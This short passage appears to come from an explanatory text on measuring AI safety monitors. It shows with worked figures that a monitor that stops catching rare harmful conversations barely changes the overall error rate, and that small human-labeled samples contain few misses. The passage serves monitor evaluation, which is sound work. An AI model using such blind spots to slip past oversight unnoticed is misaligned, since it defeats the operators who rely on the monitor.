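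As in the JSON case, the overall error rate barely changes when a monitor misses a rare harm. If the monitor with a 90% true positive rate stops catching any harmful conversations, its error rate rises only from 5.05% to 5.95%, an increase within a tolerance of two percentage points. The company can instead count only missed harmful conversations as errors. Their share of traffic rises from 0.1% to 1%, but a random sample of 1,000 human-labeled conversations would still include only about ten misses.
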